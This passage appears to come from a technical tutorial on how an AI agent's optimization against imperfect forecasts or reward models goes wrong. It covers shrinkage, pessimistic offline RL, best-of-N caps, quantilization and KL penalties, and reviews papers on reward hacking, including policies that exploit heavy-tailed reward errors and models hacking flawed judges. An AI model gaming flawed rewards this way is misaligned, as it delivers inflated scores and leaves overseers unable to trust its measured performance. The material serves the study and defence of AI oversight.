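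Hossain and colleagues had more success combining strong and weak models. The errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight model had an average correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, and raised the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But the three strongest models alone were more accurate, at 93.3 percent, because the small models' votes were more independent but more often wrong.

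A majority vote can also discard correct answers that some of its members give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

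### Agreement can't reveal a shared error

The engineers overrated work on the booking app because they expected too many patients to use it, but they would have given the same ratings if the work really had been worth more. Afrin and Shihab prove that adding any amount to an action's true value and subtracting it from every forecaster's error leaves all the forecasts unchanged. Nobody can therefore tell from the forecasts alone whether an action is worth more or the forecasters all overrated it, however many forecasters there are.

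Correlated errors weaken an audit by a separate forecaster. Suppose the agent takes whichever of ten steps has the highest average forecast from four engineers, and a fifth engineer then values that step. If any two engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the four overestimate the step by 0.75 days and the fifth overestimates it by 0.60. The developers would see a gap of only 0.15 days between the forecasts and might conclude that the first four were nearly right.

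A forecaster with different information is therefore more useful than another similar expert. If the developers add a second engineer who is as accurate as the first, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of their forecasts has 75% of the error variance of one engineer's forecast. The head of the hospital's telephone desk may know less about software and have twice the engineer's error variance, but is more likely to know how many patients still phone. If the desk head's errors are independent of the engineer's, a weighted average with two thirds of the weight on the engineer's forecast and one third on the desk head's has 67% of the engineer's error variance.

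## Conservative estimates

Shrinkage and second forecasts are both attempts to estimate an action's value accurately. An overseer can also aim for an estimate that is unlikely to be too high, by subtracting an amount from each forecast that grows with its uncertainty. The agent then takes the action with the highest

$$f_i-\lambda\,e_i$$

where $e_i$ is the SD of the forecast error for action $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With normally distributed errors, the true value of any one action is above this conservative estimate 84 percent of the time if $\lambda=1$ and 98 percent if $\lambda=2$.

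In the earlier example, the engineer forecasts 1.5 days for the payment tests, with an error SD of 0.5, and 3.0 days for the new scheduler, with an error SD of 2. The tests score $1.5-0.5\lambda$ and the scheduler $3-2\lambda$. Both score 1.0 at $\lambda=1$. The agent takes the scheduler if $\lambda$ is smaller than that and the tests if it is larger. If every action had the same error SD, the penalty would lower every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

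The 84 percent applies to an action picked in advance. If the agent takes the top-rated of ten equally good steps, that step's true value exceeds its conservative estimate only 18 percent of the time at $\lambda=1$, because all ten errors must be below one SD. Raising the figure to 95 percent would require a $\lambda$ of about 2.6.

### How a penalty differs from shrinkage

Shrinkage multiplies each forecast by its reliability, while the penalty subtracts the same amount however high or low the forecast is. The two methods therefore disagree about extreme forecasts. The table gives the scores for the tests and then the scheduler, with the higher score in bold and true values that have an SD of one day:

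| Forecasts | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | Best guess after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 3.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | **0.5** and −1.0 | **1.2** and 0.6 |
| 1.5 and 5.0 | 1.0 and **3.0** | 0.5 and **1.0** | **1.2** and 1.0 |
| −1.0 and −2.0 | **−1.5** and −4.0 | **−2.0** and −6.0 | −0.8 and **−0.4** |

When the engineer rates the scheduler at 5, the scheduler has the higher penalized score, but the tests still have the higher best guess. Under the prior, a step worth five days more than average would be a five-SD outlier, so most of that forecast is probably error. The penalty doesn't use a prior, so a lead of 3.5 days counts the same wherever it occurs. This is an advantage if the prior is wrong. If unfamiliar steps actually had an SD of 4 days, the best guess for the scheduler would be 4.0, and choosing by penalized score would have led to the better step.

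In the last row, both forecasts are below average. Shrinkage moves the scheduler's low forecast most of the way back to the average, because an unreliable forecast is weak evidence whether it is high or low. The penalty lowers the forecast further.

A penalty can lower the average value of the agent's choices. Suppose each morning brings one familiar and one unfamiliar step. The difference between their forecasts has an SD of 2.5 days, and the agent takes the unfamiliar step only if it leads by more than $1.5\lambda$. The chosen step is then worth an average of

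$$0.8\,\varphi(0.6\lambda)$$

days more than an average step. That is 0.32 days with no penalty, 0.27 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.16 at $\lambda=2$, compared with 0.40 for shrinkage. Neither kind of step is better on average, so a rule that demands a head start from one of them throws away good bets.

The penalty does better with longer lists. In titotal's simulation of 15 grounded and 15 speculative charity programs, a speculative program had the highest raw estimate 93 percent of the time. With $\lambda=2$, a speculative program would rank first about 21 percent of the time, and the chosen program would save about 150 lives on average, nearly as many as the top grounded one. Unlike the correct amount of shrinkage, the best $\lambda$ thus depends on how many candidates the agent compares.

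An overseer who knows the prior and wants the highest average value should shrink the forecasts toward the prior mean without subtracting an extra penalty. The penalty makes sense only if bad outcomes matter more than good ones of the same size, as they might if a failed scheduler would stop the hospital from taking bookings.

### Why offline reinforcement learning became pessimistic

Most of the theory of conservative estimates comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and results. A hospital might train an agent on old patient records, for example, because letting the agent try out treatments on patients would be dangerous.

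Algorithms for agents that can experiment commonly add a bonus to uncertain estimates. This often helps, because the agent tries the actions it knows least about and finds out which estimates were too high. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that an offline agent can't correct its estimates this way. Training steers it toward actions with high estimates, including unfamiliar ones whose estimates are high by mistake, but it never tries those actions to see what they are worth. Offline algorithms therefore penalize uncertain estimates instead. The resulting policy avoids actions that are poorly covered by the data even when their true value might be high, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

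An agent trained on an overseer's forecasts is in a similar position, because its reward for a step is fixed before anyone sees the result. But the main problem with offline data is that they contain too few real outcomes for some actions, whereas more forecasts from the same engineer won't correct the engineer's mistaken belief.

### A guarantee that depends on the best action

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain the danger in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* with a single choice between actions that the data cover unevenly. If each result has an error SD of 1 day, the average of $N$ results has an error SD of $1/\sqrt N$ days. Suppose a familiar kind of step is worth half a day more than average and has 100 recorded results, while a new kind is worth nothing extra and has one. The new kind has the higher average 31 percent of the time, because its single result can be far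 off. Subtracting one error SD from each average, using that average's own SD, reduces this to 8 percent, and subtracting two reduces it to 1 percent.

Their general result bounds the regret. Suppose $\Gamma(a)$ is large enough that, with high probability, every forecast is within $\Gamma(a)$ of the true value. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest value of $f(a)-\Gamma(a)$, and $a^*$ the action that is really best. Then

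$$v(\hat a)\;\ge\;f(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a)\;\ge\;f(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*)\;\ge\;v(a^*)-2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer inequalities hold because no error exceeds its bound, and the middle one holds because $\hat a$ has the highest score. The regret is therefore at most twice the uncertainty about the best action, however many badly understood alternatives there are. If an agent takes the action with the highest forecast instead, its regret is only limited to $\Gamma(a^*)+\Gamma(\hat a)$, where $\hat a$ is now that action. This limit can be very large if the action is badly understood.

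For a series of decisions, Jin and colleagues prove that the regret is at most twice the total uncertainty along the path that the best policy would follow. They also prove that, for a class of problems with linear structure, no method can do much better with the same data.

The guarantee is weak when the best action is itself unfamiliar. With $\Gamma$ set to two SDs, the limit on regret is two days if the payment tests are the best step and eight if the scheduler is. The guarantee also requires a $\Gamma$ that is valid for every action at once, which is harder to get when people supply the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) studies agents that infer rewards from human choices. Errors in the inferred rewards carry over into the agent's plans, so $\Gamma$ has to cover them too. The paper constructs such a $\Gamma$ and shows that regret still shrinks in proportion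 to $1/\sqrt n$ as the amount of data $n$ grows.

### Conservative Q-learning

Earlier offline methods that estimated uncertainty needed those estimates to be very accurate, and they had generally performed poorly. Kumar and colleagues therefore designed conservative Q-learning to work without estimating uncertainty. While fitting value estimates to the data, it also lowers them for actions the current policy favors and raises them for actions that are common in the data.

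In a one-step problem with plenty of data, the effect has a simple formula. Let $\mu(a)$ be the policy's probability of taking action $a$, $\pi_\text{data}(a)$ the action's share of the data, and $\alpha$ the strength of the adjustment. Minimizing the training loss gives

$$\text{estimate}(a)=\text{fitted value}(a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi_\text{data}(a)}-1\right)$$

If rewrites make up 10 percent of past steps and the policy proposes them half the time, their estimate falls by $4\alpha$. All other steps make up 90 percent of the data and the other half of the proposals, so their estimates rise by $0.44\alpha$. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate falls by $1.78\alpha$. The adjustment never raises this average. If $\alpha$ is large enough to cover sampling error, the method therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's value, though not on the value of each action.

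On simulated robots, the method roughly matched the best earlier ones on data from a single policy and did far better on data from several policies. For a walking robot with data from both a random and an expert policy, it scored 91.1, while the best earlier method scored 2.7.

Later work found the method too cautious. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that it tends to underestimate values excessively. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that its performance on two such mixed datasets fell as the share of random data rose. The formula may explain why. For a policy that always takes the expert's action, the penalty is $\alpha$ if that action makes up half of the data, but $99\alpha$ if it makes up 1 percent. The method penalizes rare actions, including good ones that are rare because most of the people who produced the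 data were unskilled.

### Penalizing unusual answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applied the penalty to best-of-N selection in language models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and a reward model scored them. To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the Llama model's ordinary answers to grade-school math problems (GSM8K). They treated a large prediction error as a sign that the answer was unusual, and lowered its score in proportion to the error.

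They tested the method on new problems of the same kind, on harder math problems (MATH-500), and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the accuracy in percent for the best number of answers, followed by the accuracy with 512:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 82.6, 81.1 | 81.3, 80.3 |
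| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 12.3, 10.1 | 13.6, 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 18.5, 11.0 | 22.9, 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak, but it had to be weighted fairly heavily. The weight ran from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only), and accuracy with 512 answers was 72.5 percent at 0.2, 76.0 at 0.4 and 81.0 at 0.8.

On the two harder sets, selection worked best with the penalty alone, without the reward model. The penalty picks the answer that looks most like the answering model's ordinary answers to easy math problems, so its success there shows that typical answers were more often right than highly scored ones, not that the penalty measured how wrong the reward model was. Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final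 line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer in the required format rose from 976th place to first.

The results also depended on how the researchers measured unusualness. When the small network had to reproduce the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9 percent. A larger network that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately did slightly worse than the small ones. Yu and colleagues think it had also become too good at predicting the features of unusual answers.

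### How large the penalty should be

Hahami and colleagues derive their variance penalty from an imagined opponent. The overseer believes that an action's reward follows some distribution, such as the spread of an ensemble's forecasts. The opponent may replace this distribution with a worse one but pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. For a normal distribution with mean $f$ and SD $e$, the opponent's best move is to lower the mean by $e^2/\beta$, which costs $e^2/2\beta$. The overseer is left with

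$$f-\frac{e^2}{\beta}+\frac{e^2}{2\beta}=f-\frac{e^2}{2\beta}$$

This penalty is proportional to the variance, so an SD four times as large makes the penalty sixteen times as large. The tests score $1.5-0.125/\beta$ and the scheduler scores $3-2/\beta$, so the tests rank first whenever $\beta$ is below 1.25 days.

Under another standard way of treating an uncertain reward, Hahami and colleagues get $f+e^2/2\beta$, a bonus exactly as large as the penalty. The mathematics therefore doesn't show that uncertainty should count against an action. They choose the penalty because they expect training to exploit errors in the reward. Setting $\beta$ equal to the strength of the KL penalty in training is also a convenience, since $\beta$ describes how wrong the rewards may be, while the KL penalty's strength describes how far the policy may move. They stress that the penalty is only as good as the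 uncertainty estimate, and they present no experiments.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two use ensembles, whose members differ either in a small final network or in adapters throughout the model. A third switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much its scores change. The fourth uses Bayesian statistics to calculate the uncertainty of a single linear scoring layer. The researchers trained each type on up to three sets of human or AI preferences and tested it on RewardBench, a standard collection of response pairs. Their main measure rewards a model for being confident and right and penalizes it for being confident and wrong.

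The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but one of the ensembles beat it on one training set. The starting model mattered more than the method. When the researchers kept the underlying language model fixed, results were much better if it had already learned to score responses. Larger models brought smaller and smaller improvements, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

The upper and lower confidence bounds were well calibrated on average, but the test pairs were ordinary responses, and the study did not use the estimates to train or select anything. A forecast that is accurate for ordinary responses can be wrong for the unusual ones that selection favors, and an uncertainty estimate can likewise be far too low for them.

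### Conservative scoring of reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution by predicting how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. It is thus a value forecast for a single step. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two errors in these predictions:

$$\text{error}=(\text{prediction}-q_\text{training})+(q_\text{training}-q_\text{use})$$

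Here $q_\text{training}$ is the chance of success for the model that produced the training examples, and $q_\text{use}$ is the chance for the model that must finish the solution. If a strong model succeeds from a given step 80 percent of the time and a weaker one 50 percent, a perfect prediction for the strong model is 30 percentage points too high for the weaker one. Qiao and colleagues confirmed this bias by scoring steps that a 2-billion-parameter model then had to complete. The hospital's engineer would make the same mistake by forecasting a rewrite's usefulness as if the engineer, rather than the agent, were going to finish the project.

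One method trains several scoring heads on one language model and gives more weight to the heads that seem most reliable for each step. It then multiplies each head's weight by $e^{-r/\beta_2}$, where $r$ is the head's score, so that low scores count for more. If two heads with equal initial weight predict 0.9 and 0.5, and $\beta_2=0.4$, this adjustment lowers their average from 0.70 to 0.61.

On four sets of problems with images, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. When the scores were used to select the best of 16 answers, average accuracy was 56.5 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for a standard process reward model. Without the shift toward low scores, accuracy was 55.7 percent, so conservatism itself added about 0.8 points, which is no larger than the typical variation between training runs.

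The shift depends only on how much the heads disagree. If all of them learned from the same strong model and all predict 0.8, the average stays at 0.8, even if the weaker model would succeed only half the time.

### Rejecting good unfamiliar actions

Suppose the new scheduler really is worth two days more than the payment tests. It ranks first 83 percent of the time with raw forecasts, 60 percent with $\lambda=1$, and 31 percent with $\lambda=2$. If the penalized forecasts serve as rewards, the agent learns to avoid schedulers, as it would with a pessimistic engineer.

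The agent then builds few schedulers, so the engineer gets no better at judging them and the penalty stays high. The developers could break this cycle by commissioning a few schedulers outside the agent's training and seeing how they turn out. If that reduced the error SD from 2 days to 1, the scheduler would rank first 81 percent of the time at $\lambda=2$.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

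An overseer who penalizes uncertainty also selects for errors in the uncertainty estimate. An action can get a high score because its forecast is too high or because its estimated error SD is too low. Suppose all ten steps in the standard example are equally hard to judge, but the engineer's estimates of the error SD vary by chance, with an SD of half a day. At $\lambda=2$, this adds a random error with an SD of one day to each score, which doubles the error variance. On average, the chosen step is then worth 0.89 days more than a typical step, compared with 1.09 without the penalty.

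A penalty also doesn't remove a bias that the uncertainty estimate misses. The engineer who overrates complete rewrites by five days may believe that forecasts for rewrites have the usual error SD of half a day. Subtracting two SDs lowers the forecast by one day, so it is still four days too high.

### Does conservative training make later hacking worse?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that caution can backfire. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its coefficient $\beta$ works like a KL penalty, so a higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. They used three values of $\beta$, then trained each resulting model further on math problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward.

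Sahoo and colleagues measured the damage as the area between the reward models' score and true accuracy over this later training, counting only the periods when the score was higher. It was 31.1 for the lowest $\beta$, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the highest. They propose that conservative training makes a model's responses less varied, so that they concentrate in a narrow region where the reward models disagree, and that later training quickly finds the errors there.

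Their measurements support only part of this explanation. Disagreement between the reward models rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the entropy of the models' output, a measure of its variety, stayed between 0.81 and 0.82 at all three levels. The most conservative model's output became slightly more varied during later training. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than those of the other two, although the paper's conclusion describes them as further away. The appendix is supposed to prove that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but its derivation gives the opposite result.

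The measure of damage is also fragile. It divides the score and the accuracy each by its starting value plus a tiny constant, which avoids division by zero. For the lowest $\beta$, the gap between the two reached minus 3 million. The formula gives about that value if the first measured accuracy was zero and a later one was 36 percent. Any correct answer would then make the gap hugely negative, and the measure counts negative gaps as no damage. The least conservative model may therefore look safest only because its accuracy was divided by almost zero.

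The penalty in the later training also rose with $\beta$, so the three runs differed in more than their offline training. The perfect rank correlation is weak evidence, despite the reported p-value below 0.05, because three results would fall in increasing order by chance one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single model family and that more values of $\beta$ are needed.

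Even if the effect is real, it concerns only the kind of conservatism that DPO provided, which was to keep the model close to its starting point. The later training didn't lower the reward for responses on which the reward models disagreed, so the experiment doesn't test the rule $f-\lambda e$. It does suggest that developers who train the hospital's agent cautiously at first and then reward it on the engineer's raw forecasts shouldn't assume that the early caution will still protect them.

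## Limits on how strongly the agent selects

Shrinkage, second forecasts and conservative estimates all change the forecasts. Developers can also leave the forecasts unchanged and have the agent optimize against them less strongly. They can give the agent fewer candidates, have it choose at random among those with higher forecasts, or penalize it for moving away from a trusted policy.

If the errors are normal and equally large for every step, limiting selection is a poor choice. In the ten-step example, the top-rated step's real advantage and its overestimate both average 1.09 days. Choosing from four steps lowers both figures to 0.73 days, and choosing from two lowers them to 0.40. The hospital would be less disappointed but would also get less done. Halving the forecasts would remove the disappointment without reducing the real advantage. Weaker selection makes sense only if actions with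 the very highest forecasts tend to be worse than those with slightly lower ones. That depends largely on how often the overseer makes very large errors.

### Heavy and light tails

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the chance of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t>0$. The normal distribution has light tails. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has heavy ones. The table compares them when both have an SD of one day. The last two columns give the best guess of a step's value if its forecast is that many days above average and true values are normal with an SD of one day:

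| Days | Chance of a larger error, normal | Chance of a larger error, heavy-tailed | Best guess, normal | Best guess, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 4,800 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a step rated at 10 is probably worth less than one rated at 3. A forecast of 10 could come from an average step with an error of 10, or from a step that is worth one day more and has an error of 9. Under the normal distribution, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the forecast is strong evidence for the better step. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so the forecast is weak evidence for the better step.

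### How far best-of-N can go

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work out what this means for best-of-N. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of responses whose score is at quantile $u$, where $u=0.99$ is the 99th percentile. The average true value of the chosen response is then

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

because the winner is at quantile $u$ if one of the $N$ responses is there and the other $N-1$ are below it. With 64 responses, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1 percent of scores. More candidates can therefore do harm only if $Q$ falls somewhere, and at large $N$ only its upper end matters.

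If true values have an upper limit and the errors are independent of them, the way $V(N)$ changes as $N$ grows depends on the tail of the error distribution. With normal errors, $V(N)$ keeps rising toward the highest possible value. It levels off below that value if each extra day of error reduces the probability by the same factor, as in the Laplace distribution. With heavy tails, it eventually falls back to the value of a random choice. Even with normal errors, best-of-N can end up worse than a random choice if the worst actions have the largest errors.

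In simulations with up to 512 candidates, t-distributed errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom always produced a decline in true value. With 30 degrees of freedom, the true value was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall, so a test with 512 candidates is no evidence that selecting from 50,000 would be safe.

Declines were uncommon in real data with few candidates. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 responses to each question. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of responses by score were worse than average. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the second candidate on, by a total of between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

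### Choosing a stopping point

The direct way to set a limit is to check true values on a sample. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to decide whether and where to cap $N$, and the other half to test the cap. The cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations but only 0.85 points across all 65. A reward model's overall accuracy at ranking responses predicted where a cap would help about as well as their new measure of the top scores did.

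Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, calculate the stopping point from a similar sample. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the $N$ at which the derivative of $V(N)$ is zero:

$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

It can also tune "soft" best-of-N, which picks each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda\times\text{score}}$ instead of always taking the top-scoring one. One experiment used scores that were correct except in the top 5 percent, where a higher score meant a worse response. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection gave roughly 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N.

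If $Q$ has at most one turning point, so does the true reward $V(N)$ as $N$ grows, which makes the search easy. If $Q$ rises and falls repeatedly, $V(N)$ can too, and an algorithm that stops at the first peak may stop too early. Khalaf and colleagues overstate the result by saying that the true reward has at most one turning point without requiring the same of $Q$.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* gives a rule for when to stop sampling that doesn't require true values. As the model generates answers to a question, the rule fits two normal curves to their scores and assumes the one with the higher mean represents correct answers. If the other curve is wider, the rule estimates when wrong answers will start to get the highest scores and stops sampling there, but never before 32 answers. With a reward model that often made accuracy fall as more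 answers were sampled, the rule improved accuracy on the affected problems and needed fewer answers. It didn't help on problems where accuracy kept rising, and it would fail on questions where the reward model scores wrong answers higher on average.

### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a limit that doesn't require knowing the tails of the error distribution. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the steps human engineers tend to propose, ranks the actions by forecast, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. The hospital's developers could approximate a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ by drawing 1,000 proposals from a model that imitates engineers and picking at random from the 100 with the highest forecasts.

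Let $D(a)$ be an action's probability under the trusted distribution and $P(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. The top fraction has a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer divides each probability in it by $q$ to make them add up to 1, and drops all other actions. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely:

$$P(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)\ge0$ be the harm an action does, including harm that nobody has thought of. Multiplying by $c(a)$ and adding up gives

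$$\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected harm is at most ten times what it would be if actions were drawn from the trusted distribution, however wrong the forecasts are. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilization is optimal among rules with this guarantee. A rule that made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely would break the guarantee if that action were the only harmful one. The best rule that keeps the guarantee therefore raises the probability of the top-rated actions by exactly that factor until their probabilities sum to 1.

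Best-of-10 has the same tenfold limit as the quantilizer, since $Nu^{N-1}$ never exceeds $N$, but it selects less strongly within that limit. With a reliability of 0.5, it picks steps worth 1.09 days more than average, compared with 1.24 for the quantilizer.

Suppose that one trusted proposal in 10,000 would destroy 100 days of work, and the engineer can't tell which. In the worst case, these proposals all get top forecasts:

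| $q$ | Average value, ignoring disasters | Most that disasters can cost | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.10 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | 1.88 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 2.38 | 10.00 | −7.62 |

Of these four settings, $q=0.1$ has the best guarantee. If disasters were a hundred times rarer, the best would be $q=0.001$, with a guaranteed average of 2.28 days. An overseer who used $q=0.1$ in that case would be guaranteed about half that average.

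### What the guarantee assumes

The trusted distribution has to be safe enough that ten times its harm is tolerable. *When to use quantilization* argues that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. MIRI warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

Underestimates weaken the guarantee too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers an overseer who knows only the net error, which is at most $k$ on average over the trusted distribution. Large overestimates can then hide behind underestimates. If no action is underrated by more than $c$, the quantilizer's average true value is at least

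$$\text{average forecast}-\frac kq-\frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

With $q=0.1$, $k=0$ and $c$ equal to half a day, the true value could still be 4.5 days below the forecast. Without a limit on underestimates, there is no guarantee.

The tenfold limit can also fail when the agent makes repeated choices. If the harms of the steps add up, the limit still applies to the whole project. But deleting old backups might be harmless alone and disastrous just before a database rewrite. An agent that quantilizes separately each morning can make that pair of steps 100 times as likely, and a particular sequence of 20 steps $10^{20}$ times as likely. Quantilizing whole project plans would restore the tenfold limit, but would also select much less strongly at each step.

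Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games by training networks to imitate the best-scoring human demonstrations. The scores were deliberately flawed. One game, for example, required the agent to make a simulated robot hop forward but rewarded it for leaning forward, and an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the ordinary agents in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, with $q=0.01$, and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those was pinball, the only game where the theory gave a guarantee. A network trained on a few demonstrations only approximates a quantilizer, and the top tenth of the pinball data was just 38 games.

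### Catastrophic Goodhart

A KL penalty, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, limits only how far the policy moves on average and does not cap the probability of any single action. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ has a KL divergence of $\ln 10\approx2.3$ from its trusted distribution. With the same divergence, another policy could take a one-in-a-million action about 20 percent of the time, or 200,000 times as often as under the trusted distribution.

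*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and the true values are not, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy, but almost no gain in true value.

To construct one, pick a large threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of actions with errors above $t$ from its original value $p$ to $1/t$. These actions now add at least $t\times\frac1t=1$ day to the average reward. For large $t$, the KL divergence is roughly

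$$\frac1t\,\ln\frac{1/t}{p}$$

With heavy tails, $\ln(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero. With normal errors, $\ln(1/p)$ grows like $t^2/2$, so the divergence increases. For the two distributions in the earlier table, the exact values are:

| Errors the policy seeks out | Share of its actions | KL divergence, heavy-tailed | KL divergence, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
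| Above 10 days | 10% | 0.52 | 5.0 |
| Above 100 days | 1% | 0.10 | 50 |
| Above 1,000 days | 0.1% | 0.014 | 500 |

In the last row, the quality of 99.9 percent of the agent's work is unchanged, yet its average reward has risen by at least a day. Replacing the 1 in $1/t$ with a larger constant raises the reward further, and the divergence still goes to zero. Therefore, no penalty strength rules out such policies.

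If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, a KL penalty allows real gains. When true value and error are normally distributed with standard deviations $s$ and $e$, the KL-optimal policy raises the average true value by $s^2/\beta$ and the average error by $e^2/\beta$. If $s$ and $e are both one day, a penalty with $\beta=1$ gives one day of real improvement and one day of overestimate. Halving $\beta$ doubles both. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if true value has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

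The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Capping the reward rules out these policies but can cause other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to treat a large crash as worse than a small one.

### Are reward models' errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that would maximize the larger model's score. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence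 of 13.35 but raise the average score by less than 0.03.

These reward models therefore don't seem to allow the easy exploit described in the theorem. But the researchers measured scores instead of errors, and samples of this size can't rule out extreme scores that occur once in a million texts.

Light tails also aren't enough, because errors can depend on true value. The 2022 OpenAI study saw the gold score fall under strong optimization, which independent light-tailed errors wouldn't cause, and Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the likely explanation. In one of their examples, the overseer rates very good and very bad actions exactly but makes errors with an SD of 2 for actions within 1 of the average. The highest forecasts then almost all belong to mediocre actions, so stronger selection can't raise the average true value much above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1,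 because the best of the mediocre actions need the smallest errors.)

### Setting the penalty

The right strength can depend sharply on rare errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a judge that, like the engineer who overrated complete rewrites, is wrong only about a few rare outputs. Suppose the engineer gives every proposal the same forecast except for one harmful kind, which makes up one proposal in 10,000 and gets a forecast five days higher. The optimal policy proposes the harmful kind 0.12 percent of the time at $\beta=2$ days, 1.5 percent at $\beta=1$ and 69 percent at $\beta=0.5$. Developers who tested only the first two settings could easily miss the danger in the third.

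In practice, a stronger penalty may not help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model against a flawed judge, with KL coefficients from 0 to 0.1. A stronger judge found similar reward hacking at every setting. Coste and colleagues, however, found that a large enough penalty did work, though it reduced performance.

A penalty can also preserve bad behavior that training would have removed. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a policy trained without a strong penalty hacked less than its starting model did. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 pulled the policy back toward the starting model's mix of honest and hacked answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.
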